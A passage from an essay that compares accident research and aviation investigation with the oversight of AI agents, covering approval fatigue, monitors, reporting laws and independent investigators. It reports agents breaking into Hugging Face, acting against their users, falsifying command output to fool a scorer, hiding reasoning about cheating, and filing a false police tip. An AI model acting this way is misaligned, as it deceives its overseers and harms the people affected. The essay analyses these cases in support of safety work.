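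This research on high-reliability organisations explains the Zurich control room well, where nobody had told the lone controller what the others present could do for him. It also explains Knight, whose staff left dozens of warning e-mails unread. It explains Chernobyl badly, because even a very attentive crew would have had the same faulty control rods and would not have been told about the fault. It also explains little about the 737 MAX, because the airlines belonged to one of the safest industries in the world and the fault came from the manufacturer.

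The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, so its work cannot show whether organisations with bad records had the same habits. The US Navy operated both the *Vincennes* and the carriers that the group studied for their good records.

### Vaughan and Rasmussen: how standards slip

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after launch on 28 January 1986, killing the seven people aboard. Engineers had found on earlier flights that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Each time the shuttle came back safely, they analysed the damage and accepted a little more of it as normal. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She stressed that the engineers had mostly followed their own rules, so a check for violations would have found few.

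The hot pipe at Three Mile Island and the controllers' unofficial rest at night in Zurich are clear examples of Vaughan's idea. But people can get used to a warning only if they have met it before without harm. The Lion Air pilots who crashed had never experienced a fault in MCAS, and the operators who shot down the Tornado were newly trained, so the idea explains little of what they did.

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described a more general drift towards accidents in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured people at work as moving within three boundaries. The organisation goes broke if they cross the first, the workload becomes unbearable if they cross the second, and accidents happen if they cross the third. Managers push away from the financial boundary and staff push away from the workload boundary, so together they drift towards the third. They may not notice,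 because a system with several layers of protection goes on working after somebody removes one.

Überlingen fits this almost exactly. One controller could generally have managed, the reduced radar was good enough, and the telephones had a backup. People who switch off an agent's permission requests are also saving themselves work, as Rasmussen would expect. His account explains less about the Patriot crews, whose fear of a missile pushed them towards firing, or the pilot of Flight 447, who held the nose up for reasons unrelated to cost or effort.

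Drift is also too easy to find after an accident. Nearly every organisation is short of money and time, so an investigator who looks back far enough will find some standard that had slipped, and hindsight bias makes this easier still. Most organisations that drift do not have a disaster. All four theories explain why a system was vulnerable better than they predict what a particular operator will do in the last minute.

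### What a collection of disasters cannot show

Most of these cases became well known because they ended badly. Petrov's case is an exception, but few operators who prevent an accident become famous for it. Suppose operators override a machine 1,000 times and are right 990 times, and each of the ten mistakes leads to an inquiry. Someone who read only the inquiries would conclude that overrides always do harm.

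Case studies can show how a failure happens, but not how often. To work that out, researchers also need to know how many times the failure could have occurred. Studies that include this number give less cause for alarm. In Dallas, for example, most pilots who followed another aircraft still turned away from heavy storms unless they were close to the airport.

Aviation routinely records how much flying takes place, so accident rates can be calculated. When a magazine article suggested in 2026 that American flying was becoming less safe, Daleo could check the claim against published rates in *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety*. Civil aircraft had about 4.5 accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2024, down from 6.6 in 2010. Runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without clearance, fell from 33 per million take-offs and landings in 2023 to 26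 so far in 2026. These rates do not fully settle the argument, because one large disaster barely changes them. The collision near Washington in January 2025 killed 67 people but counts as one accident.

AI has no equivalent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Without a count of the agents' runs, we can't tell whether the problem is common or extremely rare.

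### The case that AI fails in familiar ways

Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, argued in Military Times that AI is still software inside a larger system of people, processes and machines, and that engineers already understand how such systems fail. His example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. Operators had to confirm its actions, which was supposed to make it safe. But the machine often halted with an obscure error message, and operators learned to press a key to proceed, dozens or hundreds of times a day. The software had serious faults, and six patients received overdoses, three of them fatal. In one case the operator restarted the machine several times and gave another overdose each time.

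Approval fatigue was thus harming people decades before AI agents existed. The other weaknesses the cases share don't depend on the technology either. People have limited attention, whatever they are watching. Most alarms from a detector for a rare danger will be false, whether it looks for missiles or for misbehaving agents. Staff hesitate to stop expensive work, and they hesitate longer if nobody has told them they are allowed to.

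Evidence from AI supports this better than the analogy does. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) notes that the systems companies use to detect incidents already produce so many alerts that sorting them is a considerable burden on staff. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

### The case that agents are different

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, is less sure that experience will help. He thinks the agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing their goal in a way no reasonable colleague would, more than making a mistake. He discusses a proposal to let agents answer a company's technical alarms first and call a person only when they get stuck. He expects this to work in many cases, but he also expects that a fault will eventually be too complex for the agents and that their repairs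 will make it worse before they call anyone. The person they call will then have to understand the fault, the failed repairs and the agents, which may still be trying to fix it.

Hochstein compares this danger to Flight 447 and the 737 MAX, so he is partly describing a worse form of an old problem. At Knight Capital, people made the bad repairs themselves.

A more basic difference is that agents are free to choose their actions. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, filled in a form on a police website, claiming that it might know something about a murder and remembered seeing a person who matched the description. Anthropic's agents also sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. The company considers the real consequences minimal, but a designer listing forbidden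 actions would be unlikely to think of either one. As Manheim and Homewood explain, limits fixed in advance are enough only if the designer can describe the system and every situation in which the limits must hold, and nobody can do that when the range of possible actions is open.

Agents also run in many copies, which weakens the usual remedy of a second opinion. Suppose two reviewers each miss one dangerous action in ten. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss only one in a hundred. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and misses the same actions, the pair still misses one in ten.

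Some agents tamper with the evidence, whereas the pilots of Flight 447 could not have altered their flight recorders in this way. METR and Redwood found that agents had deliberately falsified the apparent output of a command in more than 7 percent of the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. The examples they saw were easy to spot, and the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer rather than people.

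Finally, nobody knows how often agents fail. Pilots are required to follow TCAS because its logic is well tested and does one narrow job, whereas an agent does thousands of different jobs and its maker may replace the model within months. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, says it is also getting harder to understand why models do what they do.

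### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson from the older cases | Does it apply to AI agents? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless | Yes | Experimenters have found signs of it in people who supervise agents |
| Frequent false alarms teach people to ignore true ones | Yes | The result depends on how rare the danger is, not on the kind of machine |
| Staff must know in advance who may stop the work | Yes | This is a matter of organisation |
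| Stop first and diagnose later | In part | Software is easier to pause than an aircraft, but the switch must reach every copy and cannot undo what agents have already done elsewhere |
| Make the dangerous action impossible | In part | An interlock can protect a live database, but not against an action that nobody foresaw |
| Check a warning against a second source | In part | The second source must be of a different kind, not another copy |
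| Keep practising the work by hand | In part | Practice helps people judge an agent's work, but nobody can take over from a thousand agents |
| Let the machine decide when time is short | Not as a general rule | Nobody has the failure rates that would justify it |

People can still let a machine decide in a narrow task where someone has compared its performance with people's, as Anthropic did with its filter. But that result doesn't justify trusting the filter with a different kind of danger.

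AI can also help the overseer by reading far more than a person could, but it does not replace other sources of warning. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents.

In one respect, AI should be easier to investigate than anything in the table. An inquiry could put an agent, unlike a pilot, back into the same situation a thousand times and count how often it misbehaves. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to rerun the models involved, and ideally to retrain them without parts of their training data to see which parts mattered. Reruns would supply some of the missing denominators, provided the agent behaves in them as it does in real work.

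Agents also leave written reasoning, which can reveal why they acted. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) warn in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that developers can spoil this evidence. They cite research in which models penalised for reasoning about cheating learned to hide their misbehaviour.

### How aviation investigates, and who investigates AI

In aviation, airlines fly the aircraft, a regulator such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the rules, and an agency such as the NTSB or the BEA investigates accidents without assigning blame. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that when these roles are not separate, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. It also draws on a proposal to separate reporting from liability under the EU's AI Act, so that companies have less reason to withhold reports.

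The aviation industry collects reports of near misses as well as accidents. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) credits FAA and NASA databases with a large part in improving safety. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976. It removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations.

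Even this system often fails to bring about change, because the NTSB can only recommend. After the 2025 collision near Washington, it called for wider use of cockpit equipment that receives other aircraft's positions. Simulations suggested that this equipment could have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the impact. By September 2026, the NTSB considered the FAA's response to 11 of 33 recommendations unacceptable (AVweb's *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses ‘Unacceptable’*). A review by the US National Academies found that the FAA and the Army had not done enough about recurring collision risks before the crash (UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington*). As with Davis-Besse, warnings were not enough without somebody who was required to act on them.

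AI companies largely investigate their own incidents, as SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* points out. Ezell and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports and usually lack private evidence such as an agent's reasoning. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording near misses.

Outside investigators have gained better terms since METR's restricted inquiry at OpenAI. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Under newer terms, six METR employees have much the same access to Anthropic's systems as the company's own risk staff. METR may publish without prior approval, subject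 to limited redactions (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds.

That access is real, but Anthropic granted it and could presumably withdraw it. Airlines do not choose who investigates their crashes, but Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consultancy with which it already has a joint business group, to be its first evaluator inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators objects to such ties. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 promises external auditors but is voluntary.

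The laws on reporting mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act covers deaths, serious damage, breaches of fundamental rights and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, with deadlines of two to 15 days. It does not cover near misses. California's law covers a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no harm has occurred, unless the deception happens during a test designed to provoke it. New York has adopted California's definition. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not have counted as a loss of control in either state.

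The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill that two members of Congress introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, would not have covered it either. The bill would make companies report incidents within 15 days and let the government order a shutdown. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it excludes events during structured testing and covers only systems offered to outside customers. The break-in began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

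Two other bills would each create an investigating body. The ROOT CAUSE Act would place a board inside the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, with no power to enforce rules or assign liability (Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*). Senator Edward Markey's bill is closer to the aviation model. It would set up an independent five-member board that could subpoena evidence, would have to publish its findings and would accept anonymous reports of near misses (ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*). Both boards would look mainly at major cyber incidents, so a case like Lemkin's lost database would probably reach either one only as a voluntary report.
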